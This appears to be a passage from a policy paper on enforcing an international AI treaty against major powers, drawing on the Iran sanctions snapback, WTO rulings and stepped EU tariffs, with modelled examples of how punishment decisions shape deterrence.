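The best-known automatic penalty is the "snapback" of UN sanctions on Iran. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran limited its nuclear programme and the Security Council lifted its sanctions. Western governments worried that Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore them. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme*, explain how the Council's Resolution 2231 prevented this. Any state in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If it failed to adopt one for any reason, including a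 veto, six earlier resolutions came back into force, so Russia and China couldn't block the return of sanctions.

France, Germany and Britain gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, only Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted for a resolution to continue sanctions relief for Iran, which needed nine votes (Global Issues, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, 2025). A Russian and Chinese attempt to delay the sanctions failed a week later, and they returned overnight on 27–28 September. Russia's representative told the Council that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback" (RFE/RL, 2025).

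Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, sets out three of the legal arguments Russia, China and Iran had for this: that the Europeans had not tried in good faith to settle the dispute, had failed to keep their promises to make sanctions relief useful to Iran, and had skipped steps in the deal's dispute procedure. That procedure sent a complaint through a joint commission, foreign ministers and an advisory board before it could reach the Council. The Europeans had started it in 2020, but the commission never met. Sedehi points out that the Europeans had earlier used the argument about skipped steps against Iran, when it cut back its commitments without finishing the procedure.

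The automatic rule restored the sanctions legally but not the means of enforcing them. The Council's sanctions committee decides by consensus, so Russia and China could block it without using a veto. By June 2026 the committee still had no chair. The two governments had apparently opposed an American request to update the sanctions list and rejected candidates for the committee's panel of experts, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). In September they vetoed a resolution that would have extended the panel's mandate and had 11 votes in favour, according to the Associated Press's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026). The panel had had no members since the sanctions returned.

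Compliance has been patchy. The EU restored its own sanctions within two days, and Turkey froze Iranian assets soon afterwards. But VOA, a US government broadcaster, reported an American accusation that Russia sent Iran attack helicopters in January 2026 despite the arms embargo.

China, which bought about 90% of Iran's oil exports, rejected the restored sanctions. Kozhanov (2026), in *Sanctions without shock*, expected Iran to keep exporting 1.3 to 1.6 million barrels a day, at or slightly below its 2025 average. The sanctions did make the oil riskier to ship, insure and finance, and Iran's discount on each barrel widened from $3–6 to $8–10 in late 2025. At 1.5 million barrels a day, the wider discount costs Iran roughly $2.5 billion a year. Some of the increase may be due to American sanctions or a well-supplied market. Later figures would not help much to isolate the effect of the restored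 sanctions, because the war that began in February 2026 also disrupted Iran's trade.

The dispute also damaged the Council. The National (2026) reported in August that members had gone a record eight months without agreeing on who should lead its committees.

Drafters of an AI treaty could avoid some of these problems. They could fund inspectors in advance and keep them in office past their fixed terms until members agree on replacements. They could also let committee decisions stand unless every member rejects them, as Sievers and Daws say some UN sanctions committees have occasionally done. The finding that starts the process is harder to automate. The EU's 2011 voting rule failed at this step because the Commission would not recommend fines. The US attempt to trigger the snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear deal, failed for a different reason. Most of the Security Council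 denied that the United States still had the right to trigger it, and the sanctions stayed lifted.

Iran also had the support of two permanent members of the UN Security Council, but it wasn't one itself. An automatic penalty against China or the United States would meet at least as much obstruction, and either country would have more ways to retaliate than Iran did.

### Punishing the major power's own small breaches

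A treaty body could start by punishing the major power's minor breaches and increase the penalty in steps. This would show that the major power is not entirely exempt from punishment, which punishing weak violators cannot show.

Suppose the major power thinks that half of all senders would never punish it, even if they punish others, and that the other half would if their resolve were high enough. It initially puts the chance that a sender would punish it at 20%. Seeing the sender punish a weak violator at a loss of 5 raises this estimate to only 21%, because senders that exempt the major power punish weak states just as readily. If the sender instead takes the same loss to impose a small penalty on the major power, the estimate rises to 42%. It rises to 50% if the sender's loss is 20, and to 67% if it is 40.

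The EU once used gradually rising tariffs to enforce a trade ruling against the United States, its largest export market. The World Trade Organization had ruled that an American tax break for exporters was an illegal subsidy, and it allowed the EU to impose heavy tariffs on about $4 billion of American goods a year. The EU started with a 5% tariff in March 2004 and planned to raise it by one percentage point a month until it reached 17%. Congress repealed the tax break that October, when the tariff had reached 12%, and the EU lifted the tariffs in January 2005.

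The rising tariff gave American exporters a reason to lobby for repeal, and they could see from the published timetable how much delay would cost. Congress also had other motives, since it put the repeal in a bill full of new tax cuts for business. The tax break was worth much less to the United States than a lead in AI might be.

Each step is a small sunk cost, while the timetable ties the sender's hands. The timetable seems to matter a good deal, because a small penalty by itself may suggest that the sender is unwilling to impose a larger one, a worry Quek attributes to Fearon. In Quek's experiments, a small sunk cost produced slightly lower ratings than no sunk cost, although the difference could easily be due to chance. The League's partial sanctions on Italy carried the same risk, since Italy could see that they left out oil.

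Sanctions that rise in steps are also far too slow for the worst violations of an AI treaty. A large data centre could exceed the draft limit on training in less than a day, too quickly for a tariff that rises monthly to stop it. Stepped sanctions suit lesser breaches, such as a late declaration of chips or a refused inspection. Enforcement can usefully begin with these, because a government planning a secret training run would probably have to commit some of them first.

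### Explaining why a case was chosen

When a sender punishes one violator and spares another, observers may think it was afraid to punish the second. The sender can publicly give a different reason for its decision, such as weak evidence or an honest mistake by the violator.

Suppose the sender has prepared, so that punishing the major power would cost it 35. It punishes the weak violator but spares the middling one, which would have cost 40 to punish. Without an explanation, the major power infers that the sender's resolve is between 5 and 40 and lowers its estimate of the chance that it would be punished to 14%. If it knows that the evidence against the middling violator was too thin for any sender to act on, its estimate stays at 68%. If it is unsure whether the evidence was that thin, it complies only if it would have put the chance of such thin evidence at two in three or more before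 seeing the decision. An explanation can therefore preserve existing deterrence, but it can't make punishing the weak violator stronger evidence of resolve.

The US Treasury's sanctions office is a good model in that it publishes a notice with each civil penalty, explaining what made the breach more or less serious and how it calculated the amount. But it usually doesn't publicise cases it closes without a penalty, which is where observers would look for favouritism. A treaty body would need to publish its reasons in both kinds of case.

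A sender can easily give reasons for its enforcement decisions, but those reasons constrain it only if somebody can later show that it departed from them, for instance by punishing a small state on evidence no stronger than the evidence it had called too thin against a large one. An independent inspectorate that published its findings would make such inconsistency easier to show. Even then, the accused can dispute the reasons, as Russia and China did over Iran. An honest explanation can also do damage. Vice President Vance was probably sincere when he said China was "more complicated" than India, but his remark suggested to Beijing that Washington was more reluctant to punish China.

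### Would a major power join?

A major power might refuse to join an agreement that could punish it. The snapback is not a counterexample, because although all five permanent members had to accept it in 2015, as Sievers and Daws note, its automatic penalty targeted Iran. Galbraith (2021) observes that Council members can be wary of allowing a resolution that will be hard to undo. A government would presumably be even warier of a penalty aimed at itself. MIRI's draft treaty gives the United States and China an effective veto largely for this reason.

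A major power may accept being bound in order to bind its rival. In the three-target example, the major power expected to gain 10 by violating when punishment was 40% likely. When punishment was 65% likely, it complied and gained nothing, which left it 10 worse off. It should still prefer the likelier punishment if this also restrains its rival and that restraint is worth more than 10 to it. This requires penalties that would work about equally well against both powers, which is difficult when one has seven times as much AI computing power as the other.

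Large states have accepted such a bargain over trade. Since 1995, World Trade Organization rulings have taken effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. The United States and the EU signed up, and China joined in 2001. All three have lost cases and often changed their laws afterwards. But the United States came to dislike the appeal judges' rulings and blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear an appeal. Governments that lose a case can still appeal, even though no one can hear it. Russia and China used a similar method against the Iran panel, so a major power may sign a binding agreement partly because it knows how to disable it later.

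Limits on the penalties could make joining easier. The snapback provision, for example, was due to expire after ten years. A right to leave an AI treaty on a few months' notice would reassure a government that feared being trapped, but it would also let a violator leave before the penalties became serious, unless they still applied to breaches it committed as a member.

The objection is weakest against preparation, because a sender can stockpile goods and open mines without anyone else's agreement. It can do this before negotiations start, and the major power would then face the same losses if it carried out a dangerous training run, whether or not it had joined the treaty. But the major power may see the stockpiles as preparation for a trade war and build its own, as China and the United States were both doing by 2026.
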